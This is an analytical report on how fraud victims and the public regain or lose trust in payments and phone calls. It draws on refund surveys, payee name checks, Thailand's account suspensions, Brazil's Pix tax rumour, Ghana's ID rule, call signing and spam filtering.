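Almost a third of people who lost money and got none of it back trusted their bank more. One likely reason is that about half of them never asked for a refund, so their bank hadn't refused them anything. Of those who didn't ask, 46% didn't realise they could get the money back, 36% thought the amount was too small to bother about, and 32% thought the scam was their own fault.

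The difference between refunded and unrefunded victims may not mean that refunds increased trust. When the survey asked how much people trusted their bank now, the two groups gave similar answers. Perhaps grateful customers remember trusting their bank less before than they really did. Customers who already trusted their bank may also have been more likely to report the scam and so get a refund. Among people who didn't ask for a refund, 11% said they didn't trust their bank to help. Nearly everyone in both groups trusted their bank at least slightly, which also makes a difference hard to detect.

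Victims were more cautious of unfamiliar sellers, especially if they had not been refunded. About 76% of unrefunded victims hesitated to buy from places they didn't recognise, compared with 62% of refunded ones. Unrefunded victims were also more likely to say they were buying less overall (35% against 28%), though that difference could be due to chance. In the Payment Systems Regulator's 2024 survey, one in four victims had stopped using certain websites, and refunds made little or no difference to how confident people felt about paying and shopping.

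Only 53% of refunded victims were confident that they would get their money back if they sent money to a fraudster again, compared with 27% of all adults. A customer who thinks her first refund was luck will behave more like someone with no protection.

Refunds made little difference to trust in a survey of poorer UK households. In *The Impact of Fraud on Financial Inclusion in the UK*, Abbasova and Subramanian (2026) surveyed people with household incomes below £40,000 in October 2025 for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Nearly 600 of them had lost money to fraud. Among those who got a full refund, 74% had lost trust in financial services or digital payments, compared with 79% of those who got nothing back.

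The two surveys asked different questions. Abbasova and Subramanian asked how far the fraud had affected people's trust in "financial institutions or online services", while the regulator asked separately about the victim's own bank and other kinds of company. Among the regulator's respondents, 38% trusted social media companies less after the fraud, but only 10% trusted their bank less. Someone who got a refund after falling for a fake Facebook advertisement might trust her bank more and Facebook less, which would fit both results.

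Income may matter as well. Of the low-income victims who lost money, 43% said the fraud had affected their ability to pay essential bills quite a bit or a great deal. One borrowed money to pay the rent. Abbasova and Subramanian suggest that, for people with no savings, a refund doesn't undo the damage done while they waited for it. People who got only part of their money back fared worst. Almost half had trouble keeping or opening an account or getting credit, compared with about a quarter of those who were fully refunded. The reason isn't clear from the survey, but people with partial refunds may have had more complicated cases or longer disputes with their bank.

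### When the bank finds the culprit

In the regulator's 2025 survey, 68% of victims said getting their money back was their top priority, while 9% chose seeing the fraudster in jail and 6% a police investigation. But a study of an American bank suggests that finding out who committed the fraud and telling the victim may strongly affect whether customers stay.

*Mitigating Churn After Online Financial Fraud* (Somanchi, Kanuri and Telang, 2025) used five years of records on 422,953 bank customers, of whom 22,953 had reported a single fraud on their account. The bank refunded all the fraud victims but identified the culprit in only about 13% of cases (Kanuri, *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases*).

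Victims whose bank couldn't name a culprit were 41% more likely to leave than customers who had never been defrauded, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 57%. Victims whose bank did name one were 62% *less* likely to leave, with an interval of 31% to 94%. If 4% of ordinary customers left over some period, about 5.6% of the victims with an unsolved case would leave, and about 1.5% of those with a solved one. (Kanuri also writes that victims with solved cases were 60% more likely to stay, which can't be right, because nearly all customers stay anyway.)

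Marketing researchers call this the service recovery paradox, in which a company that fixes a problem well ends up with more loyal customers than if nothing had gone wrong. The researchers think customers judge the bank's competence by whether it can trace the thief. *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers* (Roddel, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment that supported this. Finding the culprit helped the bank's reputation for longer than failing to find them hurt it. Newer customers and those who rarely dealt with the bank were the most likely to leave over an unsolved case, which fits the counting model.

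Under the counting model, identifying the culprit might also help preserve trust in the bank. If a customer learns that a particular shop misused her card, she can count the fraud against the shop instead of the bank. If nobody can tell her what happened, she may count it against the bank.

*Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty*, an earlier conference paper by Somanchi and Telang (2016), raises doubts about what "identified" means. It uses data from 2008 to 2013 from what appears to be the same bank, and sorts customers' complaints by how the bank resolved them.

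| Result of the complaint | Customers | Left the bank within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit unknown, bank refunded | 20,104 | 6.7% |
| Traced to a shop or other merchant, which refunded | 3,034 | 5.7% |
| Customer withdrew the complaint | 1,210 | 5.5% |
| Bank decided the payment was genuine, no refund | 1,962 | 13.1% |
| Similar customers with no fraud | 59,764 | 3.8% |

The merchant cases make up 13% of the refunded complaints, the same share as the solved cases in the 2025 study, so they may well be the same group. If they are, "finding the culprit" often meant tracing a charge to a shop, and Somanchi and Telang say that some of these charges were the shop's mistake rather than fraud. In the 2016 paper, these customers were more likely to leave than customers with no fraud, by about 2.3 percentage points after adjustment, a marginally significant difference. The 2025 study used different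 methods and may have grouped the cases differently. Even so, a result that changes direction between two papers by some of the same researchers is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

Solved cases may also differ from unsolved ones in ways that affect loyalty. A wrong charge from a shop the customer knows is probably less frightening than an unexplained withdrawal, and it is also easier to trace. In the 2016 data, customers with merchant cases had larger balances and had been with the bank for an average of 70 months, compared with 55 months for customers whose culprit was unknown. Researchers can adjust for balances and time with the bank, but it's much harder to adjust for how alarming the fraud was.

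Timing could also bias the comparison. A customer who closes her account in the first week may leave before the bank finds the culprit. If researchers count her case as unsolved, the unsolved group will include people who left early, while the solved group will contain only people who stayed until the bank found someone. That could make victims with solved cases look more loyal even than customers who were never defrauded. Researchers can avoid this by counting departures only from the day the bank closed each case.

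The loss of customers after unsolved fraud is better established because both papers found it, but its size is uncertain. The 2016 paper estimated a loss of about three percentage points when it compared victims with similar customers who hadn't been defrauded, but only one point when it compared victims with other victims who might leave later.

Customers whose claims the bank rejected left about twice as often as refunded victims whose culprit was unknown. Some of the rejected claims were mistaken or dishonest, so the refusal may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is the only evidence here on refusals that comes from account records rather than surveys. It suggests that a refund keeps some customers who would otherwise leave, even if it doesn't fully repair the relationship.

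Banks can't do much to raise the share of solved cases quickly, since thieves hide their tracks, but they can control what they tell victims whose cases remain unsolved. Kanuri told Banking Dive that a bank should say plainly when it hasn't found anyone and then follow up with the customer. It could also explain how the thief probably got in and what it has changed since. Few of the American card fraud victims whom Alashwali and colleagues surveyed got a full explanation. A bank could test whether fuller explanations help it keep customers by sending them to a random half of fraud victims and comparing how many in each half are still customers a year later.

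## Payment checks and account freezes

A refund reaches the victim only after the thief has taken the money, so banks, phone companies and governments also try to stop thieves earlier by checking names, holding suspicious money or asking for identity papers. Any such control misses some frauds and stops or delays some honest payments. Users' reactions seem to depend heavily on who is harmed when an honest payment is stopped or delayed. A payer who gets a needless warning loses a few seconds, but a street trader whose bank holds her takings by mistake may be unable to buy the next day's stock.

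### How a name check works

Until recently, European banks usually didn't check whether the name on a transfer matched the account number. They sent the money to the account number, so a customer who entered her plumber's name with a thief's account number paid the thief. In 2023 France's Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, a forum of banks, shops, consumers and officials, advised banks to tell customers when nobody was checking for a match (*Rapport annuel 2025*, 2026).

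A name check compares the name the payer enters with the name on the recipient's account before the payment leaves. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the European version, which euro-area banks now have to provide at no extra cost. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which returns one of four answers, and the payer then decides whether to go ahead. The table includes early results from Luxembourg, taken from *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* by ABBL, the country's bankers' association.

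| Answer | Meaning | Share of checks in Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account | 60% |
| Close match | The name is slightly wrong, and the payer sees the right one | 19% |
| No match | The name doesn't fit the account | 14% |
| Verification not possible | The check produced no result | 7% |

Very few of the mismatches can have been frauds. The bankers' association blames them on trade names, abbreviations and acronyms, according to Chronicle.lu's *Verification of Payee System Successfully Implemented by Luxembourg Banks*. A restaurant called Chez Marie, for example, may have an account under a company name its customers don't know.

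If one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, which is about the Irish figure for all payments, and the check returns "no match" for every fraud, then a 14% "no match" rate would produce about 1,400 warnings for each fraud. A customer who kept track of these warnings would soon learn to click past them. The rate should fall as people correct the names they have saved, but even at 2% there would be 200 warnings for every fraud.

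These false alarms do little harm by themselves, because the payer can still send the money. The risk is that payers get used to ignoring warnings. In Britain, a payer who ignores a correct warning out of habit could also lose her refund.

### Which frauds it stops

The check works best when the payer knows whom she wants to pay and the thief has changed only the account number. Suppose a thief gets into a builder's email and sends a customer the builder's real invoice with a new account number. The new account is in someone else's name, so the check returns "no match", and the customer can ring the builder before paying.

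French police group this trick with "president fraud", in which someone impersonates the head of a company and orders an employee to make an urgent, secret transfer. They learned of 640 such cases against companies and public bodies in 2025, with losses of €43 million, compared with 680 cases and €36 million in 2024. The name check is much weaker against this fraud because the impersonator can give the employee the mule's name along with the account number.

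Fake sellers have the same advantage. A shopper who buys a bicycle from a stranger enters the name he gave her, gets a match, and never receives the bicycle. The match shows who owns the account, not whether he has a bicycle, but it may well reassure her.

A persuasive caller can also explain away a name mismatch, for example by saying the bank keeps its "safe accounts" in a colleague's name. Impersonating a bank adviser is the most common form of manipulation in France, according to Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). The fake adviser typically persuades customers to approve a payment by telling them they are cancelling it. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement warns that manipulation makes people less receptive to their bank's messages, and concludes that banks have to protect some customers even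 against their wishes.

### What anyone has measured

Britain's name check, Confirmation of Payee, is the older and larger test. More than 320 organisations offer it, it covers over 99% of Faster Payments, and banks complete more than 2 million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. British banks mainly check the first payment to a new recipient, while the European rule applies to later payments as well.

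The regulator says the service has succeeded in preventing fraud and given customers more confidence. But the regulator itself required banks to adopt the service, and the confidence figures in the same announcement come from its survey of fraud victims, which provides evidence about refunds, not name checks.

The independent evaluation of British scam policy, Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation*, doesn't cover Confirmation of Payee, the name check on transfers. The last firms had to join the scheme by October 2024, when the refund rule took effect, so some of the fall in scam losses that the evaluation found could be due to the name check. In the following year, when the check covered nearly every transfer, thieves still persuaded British customers to make tens of thousands of scam payments a month.

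In France, fraud by manipulation rose by 34% to €516 million in 2025 and made up 41.6% of all payment fraud, up from 21.6% in 2021. The Observatoire estimates this total by adding fraud on online bank transfers to fraud on card payments that the cardholder had to approve with a second security step. Nearly all of the rise came from transfers, where fraud went from €244 million to €376 million.

But the name check operated only for the last 12 weeks of that year. In *Des taux de fraude maîtrisés sur l'ensemble des moyens de paiement* (2026), the Banque de France reported that manipulation fraud was already up by 37% in the first half, and said it expected the check to help fight it. The 2026 figures will be a better test, but still an imperfect one, because in May 2026 France also opened a national register of accounts that banks suspect of fraud.

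Banking secrecy used to stop French banks from sharing information about suspicious accounts. Now a bank that spots one has to report it to the register, and other banks can consider the report when assessing their customers' transfers. The bank that holds the account investigates and gives its opinion, and a bank that reported an account by mistake can correct the entry. An honest person on the register therefore depends on the banks to notice the error. In Thailand, similar errors affected market stallholders.

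### Thailand's suspended accounts

A Thai royal decree of 2025 requires banks to temporarily halt transactions they suspect are linked to a mule account, so that the authorities can trace stolen money and return it to victims. The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025) reports that, according to the ministry, banks hold only the suspicious sum and the account otherwise works normally. A full freeze needs a formal seizure order from the police.

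The trace reached honest traders because thieves spend stolen money with them. Victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, said Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). In a hypothetical case, a victim sends 50,000 baht to a mule account on Monday morning. By Tuesday the mule has sent 30,000 to two accomplices and spent the rest on a phone, groceries and chicken rice, all by scanning the sellers' QR codes.

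Investigators find the first account to receive the stolen money empty. Following every payment out of it leads them to the accomplices' accounts, but also to those of the phone shop, the grocer and the chicken rice stall. Each further step recovers more stolen money and catches more innocent people. The stallholder can't protect herself by being careful, because a mule who scans her payment code looks like any other customer.

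Investigators and banks had recently widened the trace. Daranee acknowledged that this had led to more suspensions, according to The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). Daranee also said that some customers had seen alarming balances, The Phuket News reported. One cause was a technical fault on 1 September, which left some accounts showing old balances until the next day. The other was that police sometimes ordered a bank to hold more than the account contained, which produced a negative balance. A stallholder who had received 5,000 baht for a catering order and had 500 left after buying ingredients could have seen a balance of minus 4,500 baht, even though the bank was holding only the suspicious sum.

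Complaints spread on social media over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, and people queued at cash machines to empty their accounts. Photographs from the following Monday show notices refusing transfers at a satay seller's in Nakhon Ratchasima and a chicken rice shop in Chanthaburi. Small vendors often have only one account and live on each day's takings, as the Bangkok Post noted, so even a short suspension could stop them trading.

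Other traders kept accepting transfers. Vendors at a market in Chiang Mai told Chiang Mai Citylife that they couldn't sell their goods otherwise (*Vendors continue using QR Payments despite mule account freeze risks*, 2025). One was worried but said most of his customers might not have cash. Another thought her sales were too small for anyone to freeze her account.

The risk to an average user was low. Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts in the week before the panic, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). PromptPay, the national instant payment system, has roughly 46 million users, so banks suspended about one account for every 4,600 users. Traders ran a higher risk because strangers pay them all day. Officials said that 10,000 was not a significant increase, which is hard to reconcile with Daranee's remark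 about the wider trace. If they were right, the frightening news did more damage than any change in the risk.

### The promise to release money within hours

On Monday 15 September the central bank and the bankers' association announced that banks would release innocent people's money within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. Khaosod English reported a faster schedule, with three rounds of reviews a day, each taking no more than two hours. Banks would also message customers on the night of a suspension, and suspend only accounts directly connected to a fraud. Within about a week, a new system was supposed to start releasing innocent people's accounts without waiting for them to complain.

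Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on the Sunday and released only 11. According to The Nation, this was because most of the others had a direct link to the stolen money. But Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) quotes Daranee blaming "verification limitations", which would mean that officials couldn't yet tell who was innocent. A direct link is also a poor test of guilt, since a chicken rice stall has one if a money mule buys a meal there with stolen money.

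More than 1,300 people had asked the government's anti-scam centre for their accounts back, but only 300 had supplied the necessary details, and officials released about a tenth of those 300 people's accounts. They said the rest behaved like mule accounts. That may be true, since mules also have reason to complain. But an honest trader still had to find the right hotline, supply the right papers and wait, and the bank that had held her money by mistake lost nothing.

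Cash withdrawals reached a record THB127 billion in September, according to a candidate of the opposition People's Party, who suspected politicians of stocking up on cash to buy votes. By his figures, the other three months he examined added only about THB34 billion combined. The central bank answered that people had withdrawn cash because they feared suspensions, that more merchants had also switched to cash, and that payments returned to normal from October (The Nation's *BOT rebuts People’s Party, says THB160 billion cash spike not vote-buying* (2026)). The queues and the traders' notices support its explanation of the withdrawals, but the evidence for how quickly payments recovered comes mostly from the bank itself.

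PromptPay's totals are consistent with a full recovery but can't confirm it. The system handled more than 76 million payments a day in September 2025, according to The Nation's *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams*, and over 2.5 billion in March 2026, or about 81 million a day, according to Bangkok Bank's *Thailand’s Cashless Economy Enters a New Phase* (2026). Two figures six months apart would miss a dip of a few weeks, and they don't show whether the satay seller took down her notice.

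If the central bank is right, the episode lasted weeks. The quick promise of release probably helped shorten it, as did many traders' inability to afford refusing transfers for long. Traders who had stopped accepting transfers could also see neighbouring stalls take QR payments every day without losing their accounts, evidence that most people in a learning trap don't get. Nobody has tested which of these mattered most. The confusion on that first Monday, when officials promised fast releases but released about one applicant in ten, probably made things worse.

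### Brazil's tax that didn't exist

Payments by Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil launched in 2020, fell even though officials didn't hold anyone's money. From 1 January 2025, a new rule extended banks' existing reporting to the tax authority to cover digital banks, card companies and Pix. Institutions had to report customers who moved more than R$5,000 a month, or R$15,000 for businesses. The rule created no tax. It also raised the reporting thresholds from R$2,000 and R$6,000, as Luciano and Fleck explain in *How Disinformation Is Undermining Trust In Brazil’s Most Used Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025).

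Nascimento, Cesarino and Soares (2026), in *Ecossistema de desinformação e radicalização*, trace how the new reporting rule led to rumours of a tax on Pix. On 4 January a lawyer posted a video about the new reports that said nothing about charges on Pix. Two days later a senator responded that their real purpose was to tax Pix. A faked video of the finance minister, Fernando Haddad, announcing taxes on pets and pregnancies circulated the same week. Haddad denied the rumours on 9 January. On 14 January an opposition congressman, Nikolas Ferreira, posted a video that reached 300 million views within 48 hours. He said the rule wouldn't tax Pix but he didn't doubt the government might do so one day. The government withdrew the rule the next day and issued a decree confirming that Pix was free and private.

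Brazilians made 1.25 billion Pix payments from 4 to 10 January, 10.9% fewer than in the comparable period of December. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, called it the largest fall since Pix began, but reported that the central bank denied any connection with the rumour.

Payments would have fallen in January even without the rumour, because Brazilians spend heavily in December, when many employees receive a year-end bonus and people shop for Christmas. It is unclear how large that fall would have been, and the comparisons with earlier years don't quite agree. Nascimento and colleagues call 10.9% the largest fall between December and January *since 2022*, so the 2022 fall may have been as large or larger, with no tax rumour to explain it. Luciano and Fleck call the fall the largest for the first half of January since Pix began. If payments normally drop 7% in January (an invented figure),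 they would have gone from 100 to 93 without the rumour, but they actually went to 89.1. The rumour would then have removed about 4% of payments, which accounts for well under half of the 10.9% fall.

The timing also suggests that much of the fall was seasonal. The week of the 10.9% fall ended four days before Ferreira's video appeared. In the second half of January, after the video had drawn hundreds of millions of views, payments were about 13% below December, only two points lower than before it. According to official figures, the early fall came mainly from people on low incomes. Nascimento and colleagues describe this group as the most afraid of penalties, but it may also be the group that cuts back most after Christmas.

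The rumour damaged trust in Pix much more than use of it. In a survey of 1,200 Brazilians by the polling firm Quaest, 87% had come across the rumour and about 67% believed the government would charge for Pix payments. Even if the rumour caused the whole 13% fall in payments, about seven in eight still went ahead.

Some losses were much heavier than the average. After the government had withdrawn the rule, a street peanut vendor told Luciano and Fleck's sources that his Pix sales had fallen from up to R$800 a day to R$150 because customers preferred cash.

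### Why withdrawing the rule didn't end it

In the Quaest survey, 45% didn't know that the government had withdrawn the rule, and 31% of those who had seen the false story didn't know that the government had denied it. People who did know about the withdrawal may have wrongly concluded that the hostile video was right, because the government cancelled the rule the day after it. Nascimento and colleagues date the start of a gradual recovery to 18 January, after which payments returned to about their late-2024 level.

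Fraudsters exploited the confusion. Researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro counted fraudulent adverts on Meta's social networks about the Pix rules and about money that people could supposedly claim. They found 752 in the six days from 10 to 15 January and 1,018 in the next six days, a rise of 35.4% after the withdrawal, according to Valor Econômico's *Attempted scams and fraud increase by 35.4% in January* (2025). These counts don't measure how many people lost money. Other thieves sent WhatsApp messages with the tax authority's logo, demanding payment of the imaginary tax and threatening to block the victim's taxpayer number. This scam can still work after the rule's withdrawal, because it depends only on the victim believing in the tax.

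Ordinary use also does little to dispel this kind of rumour. A Thai trader who accepts transfers for a month and keeps her account has learned something about the risk of a freeze, but a Brazilian who pays by Pix for a month without being taxed has learned only that there is no tax yet. Ferreira's warning was about the future. Using Pix doesn't settle the fear of surveillance either, because she can't see whether anyone is watching.

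The government might have done better to start by explaining that the rule raised the monitoring thresholds. A bank customer who moved R$3,000 a month was above the old limit for individuals and below the new one, so the rule would have meant less monitoring for her. That message would have been harder to distort than a plain denial, although customers of digital banks, which the old system hadn't covered, would not have benefited from the higher thresholds. Haddad's denial came five days after the first video, when the argument was already about a tax.

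### Identity papers in Ghana

In 2021 MTN Ghana began requiring customers to show identification when they withdrew cash. The agent must select the document type and enter the document's number before completing the withdrawal. The rule is supposed to make it harder for a thief to turn stolen money into untraceable cash.

Senyo (2021), in *Ghana’s new mobile money rule could derail financial inclusion*, warned that requiring formal identification would shut people out. He wrote that only about 15.5 million of Ghana's 30 million people had registered for it, and that those without it tended to be poor and to live in remote villages where mobile money was the only financial service. Replacing a lost document was slow. He also doubted that the rule would stop thieves, since the country's databases were poorly connected and agents couldn't easily recognise false cards.

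The 15.5 million figure probably overstates the problem, because many of the other 14.5 million were children. The figure comes from the authority that issues the national identity card, but MTN also accepted five other documents, including voter cards, passports and health insurance cards. Senyo wrote within weeks of the announcement, so he was predicting an effect, and his article has no count of customers whom agents turned away. His earlier research found that people are more open to mobile money when they expect it to take little effort, which makes his prediction reasonable but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

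The rule could also expose some customers to more fraud. A woman without papers may ask a neighbour with a card to withdraw her money, and she would then have to trust the neighbour with the cash and perhaps her PIN.

Ghana had no reported panic comparable to Thailand's, perhaps because customers knew exactly what the agent would ask for. Thai traders couldn't know whether their accounts would be frozen next. But neither time nor news of falling fraud will help a Ghanaian customer without the required document, who will face the same obstacle at every withdrawal until she gets one or the rule changes.

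Senyo instead preferred software that detects suspicious payments and blocks them temporarily while someone investigates. Most customers would not have to carry papers, but the burden would fall entirely on the few whose payments it blocked by mistake, much as it did on traders in Thailand four years later. Whether they tolerated this would depend on how quickly they could reach someone able to release the money. In a village, that may require an agent who has a number to call.

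## Services and channels that people abandoned

Thai traders who had refused transfers seem to have started accepting them again within weeks, and Brazilians went back to Pix. People stay away from some channels much longer. Most Americans don't answer calls from numbers they don't recognise, and they show no sign of starting again.

Whether people come back probably depends on four things: whether they have an easy substitute, can see that the fault is fixed, can tell honest parties from dishonest ones, and keep dealing with honest ones. Someone with a good substitute and none of the other three is in the learning trap and has little reason to try to get out.

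Customers' decisions to leave a service are evidence about trust if the service is still open. If a company or government closed it, nobody can know how many customers would have stayed.

### Calls from unknown numbers

In a July 2020 survey of 10,211 American adults, only 19% said they generally answered cellphone calls from unknown numbers, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020). Another 67% said they didn't answer but checked for a voicemail, and 14% said they ignored any voicemail too.

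About nine in ten respondents thought that callers and others often or sometimes pretend to be someone else to steal personal information. That doesn't prove that fear of scams keeps people from answering, and Pew says the reasons are unclear. Some people may be busy or tired of sales calls. Black and Hispanic adults and people on low incomes were more likely than others to think this impersonation happens often, but they were also more likely to pick up. Perhaps missing a call about a job or a benefit would hurt them more.

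Newer surveys show no recovery, but most come from firms that sell protection against unwanted calls and so have an interest in alarming results. One of these firms, Hiya, surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries between December 2025 and January 2026. *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel*, Hiya's report, found that 14% of people answer an unknown number immediately, 28% reject the call and 41% wait to see if the caller leaves a voicemail. According to Information Security Buzz, a 2026 survey by Cloaked, which sells privacy tools, found that about eight in ten Americans rarely or never answer calls or texts from numbers they don't recognise.

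The independent pollster YouGov similarly found that 13% of Americans often answer unknown numbers. The figure was 32% in India and 31% in China, so owning a mobile phone doesn't inevitably lead people to ignore these calls. The surveys used slightly different questions, and we can't tell from them whether Americans answer less than in 2020, but they make it unlikely that Americans have gone back to answering.

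Voicemail helps explain why people may keep ignoring unknown calls even after junk calls become rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a genuine call is worth 10 to the person who receives it and answering a junk call is worth −1. Without voicemail, she should answer if more than one unknown call in 11 is genuine. Now suppose that genuine callers leave messages and that calling them back gets her 9 of the 10. Answering straight away then gains her only 1, so she should do it only if more than half of unknown calls are genuine. If junk fell from 90% of unknown calls to 60%, she would still do better to let them go to voicemail.

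She also learns from voicemail that honest callers leave messages, which gives her a reason to keep not answering the phone.

### How callers forge a number

The caller's side supplies the number that appears on a ringing phone. There are good reasons to let callers change it, for example so that a business can show its main number on every call from its staff. But someone calling over the internet can use software to show somebody else's number, and for decades the networks passed such numbers on without checking them.

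Blocking the number does little good, because the caller can display a different one next time. Callers can also choose a number that resembles the recipient's own, since people are more likely to answer a call that looks local. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020) calls this neighbour spoofing. Some scammers display a specific organisation's number. UW Health (2022), a health system in Wisconsin, warned patients that scammers might be displaying its clinics' numbers, so a patient who had saved her clinic as a contact could have seen its name on her screen when a scammer called.

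### How call signing works

In 2019 the US Congress ordered phone companies to adopt a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN. They have been installing it for roughly five years, according to Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, explains the steps in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). If a clinic phones a patient, they go like this:

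1. The clinic's phone company rates the call. It gives an A if it knows the clinic and knows that the clinic may use the number, a B if it knows only the clinic, and a C if it knows neither, as with a call that has just arrived from abroad.
2. It puts the number, its own name and the rating into a small digital token. It signs the token with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
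3. Any companies in the middle pass the token along with the call.
4. The patient's phone company looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the number on the way, the check fails.
5. The patient's phone company can then use the result to decide whether to block the call, label it as probable spam or show a tick on the patient's screen.

A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls and must renew it regularly. Eleven approved organisations issue the certificates. In principle, the system can throw out a company that signs dishonestly.

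### Why signing hasn't brought answering back

Many calls lose their signatures on the way because signatures travel only over internet-based networks, and some phone companies still use older equipment. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) cites figures showing that companies signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls arrived with a valid signature. The share arriving signed has since risen, reaching 54.8% in August 2026, according to TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on data from hundreds of phone companies that use the firm's signing software. Between the largest American carriers, 84% of traffic was signed in early 2025, according to TNS (2025), another call-protection firm.

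A gap like this is worse than it sounds, because a missing signature tells the patient's phone company almost nothing. The call may come from a thief, or from a clinic whose local phone company has old equipment. The FCC suspects that some companies send calls through old networks on purpose to get rid of the signatures. Nassar et al. (2026), in *Robocalls*, add that the system can't fully authenticate calls from abroad, and that robocallers have adapted to this. (A robocall is one that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice.)

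A signature is also only as reliable as the company that signs. Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so a careless one has little reason to question a customer who makes a lot of them. Lingo Telecom gave A ratings to calls with forged numbers because it had accepted a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in the calls they signed, 71% of signed calls had an A rating in August 2026, according to TransNexus. The bad companies may be few, but other companies keep accepting their calls. One robocall research firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, while more than 10,000 providers are registered with the regulator.

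Even with an accurate A rating, the patient doesn't know who is calling. A scammer who rents a number under a company name is entitled to use it, so their calls can correctly be rated A. In its Federal Register proposal (2025), the FCC acknowledges that people might wrongly take a tick to mean that the call isn't a scam. The name check on bank transfers has the same weakness.

Some measures of robocalls have improved. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* says complaints fell significantly over the years to 2024, and Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread* says American robocall volume fell sharply in the year to April 2026. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* reported that about a third of calls signed with a C were robocalls, compared with 7.8% in TransNexus's August 2026 figures, though the two sources may count robocalls differently. But Telecompetitor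 also reports that 34% of people in the Hiya survey trusted phone calls less than they had a year earlier. People who don't answer calls can't notice that fewer of them are deceptive, but they can still see that many unknown numbers call them.

The FCC has proposed requiring phone companies that show a tick to show a verified name as well. In one survey it cites, 73% of people said they would answer if they saw the caller's name. But people usually overstate what they would do, and the firms that collect such figures tend to sell caller-naming services. One of them, TransUnion, says people are up to 105% more likely to answer a call that shows a company's name. Even if that full increase applied to Hiya's 14%, about seven in ten people still wouldn't answer straight away.

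### What this costs honest callers

Unanswered calls became a problem for health workers during the pandemic, when they had to phone people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Pew found that people who ignored both unknown calls and voicemails were less likely to be willing to talk to a health official, share information and quarantine. Some would probably have refused even if they had answered.

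*Effect of Text Messaging and Behavioral Interventions on COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake* reports a trial of vaccine reminders in which staff phoned one group of patients without texting first. Of the 273 patients they called, 150 (55%) were unreachable and only six booked a vaccination. Patients in another group got a text and could reply to ask for a call. Staff phoned 178 who had asked, and 85 of them (48%) were still unreachable. Wrong numbers and busy days explain some of the missed calls, so these rates aren't a pure measure of distrust.

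Commercial surveys suggest that patients want calls from their health providers. In a survey by First Orion, which sells caller naming, 76% of respondents said they had ignored a call from a health provider because they didn't know who was calling, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Your patients aren’t taking your calls because they don’t know who’s calling*. Their caution is reasonable, since 38% of Americans got a scam call in 2025 from someone posing as one of their providers, according to *Voice Scams* by Schinnerer (2026), who works for TNS. Estimates of how many people have missed an important call range from 66% to 82%, but respondents decided for themselves what counted as important.

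Some patients get around the problem by scheduling calls. In *Gauging the Changing Landscape*, a study of Hispanic women with breast cancer, one patient said she knew her doctor would call between one and two o'clock, so she answered then and ignored all other calls. Scheduling gives the patient a reason to trust the call that a signature can't, because she arranged it herself, but it doesn't help a clinic that needs to reach her unexpectedly.

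### Email survived a worse flood

Spam made up 40% of email in 2003 and a monthly average of 73% in 2004, according to a filtering company's figures cited by Pew Research Center (2005). FamVin's *Spam Eroding People's Trust* (2003), which reprints a Pew announcement, reports that a quarter of American email users were using email less because of spam. Some also feared that filters would discard genuine messages.

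Pew Research Center's *Spam 2007* (2007) tracked what happened next.

| Share of American email users | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam has made them trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| Spam has reduced their use of email | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Have ordered something from spam | 7% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Americans went back to using debit cards after the Target breach, but their trust didn't recover. With email, 91% of internet users had it in both 2003 and 2007. The share who called spam a big problem fell from 25% to 18% over that period, although more people than before reported an increase in the spam they received.

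Filters probably explain part of this. By 2007, 71% of users had one from their email provider or employer. In 2004, 73 of every 100 messages were spam. A filter that caught 95% of spam and wrongly removed 1% of genuine messages (invented rates) would have let through about four spam messages and 27 genuine ones. Spam would then have been about 12% of what the user saw, compared with the 40% that someone without a filter saw a year earlier. In early 2005, 47% of users had noticed no change in the spam reaching their personal accounts over the past year, although its share of all email had nearly doubled.

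A recipient's email provider can install a spam filter without help from anyone else, whereas call signing fails if any company along the way drops the token. A filter can also read a message before the recipient does, but a phone company has to judge a call by its number, signature and calling pattern, because a call has no content until someone answers. A filter's mistakes are easy to undo because the message waits in the spam folder, though only 51% of users looked there even once in a while. American phone companies do block suspicious calls, but a patient can't go back and listen to a call that never reached her.

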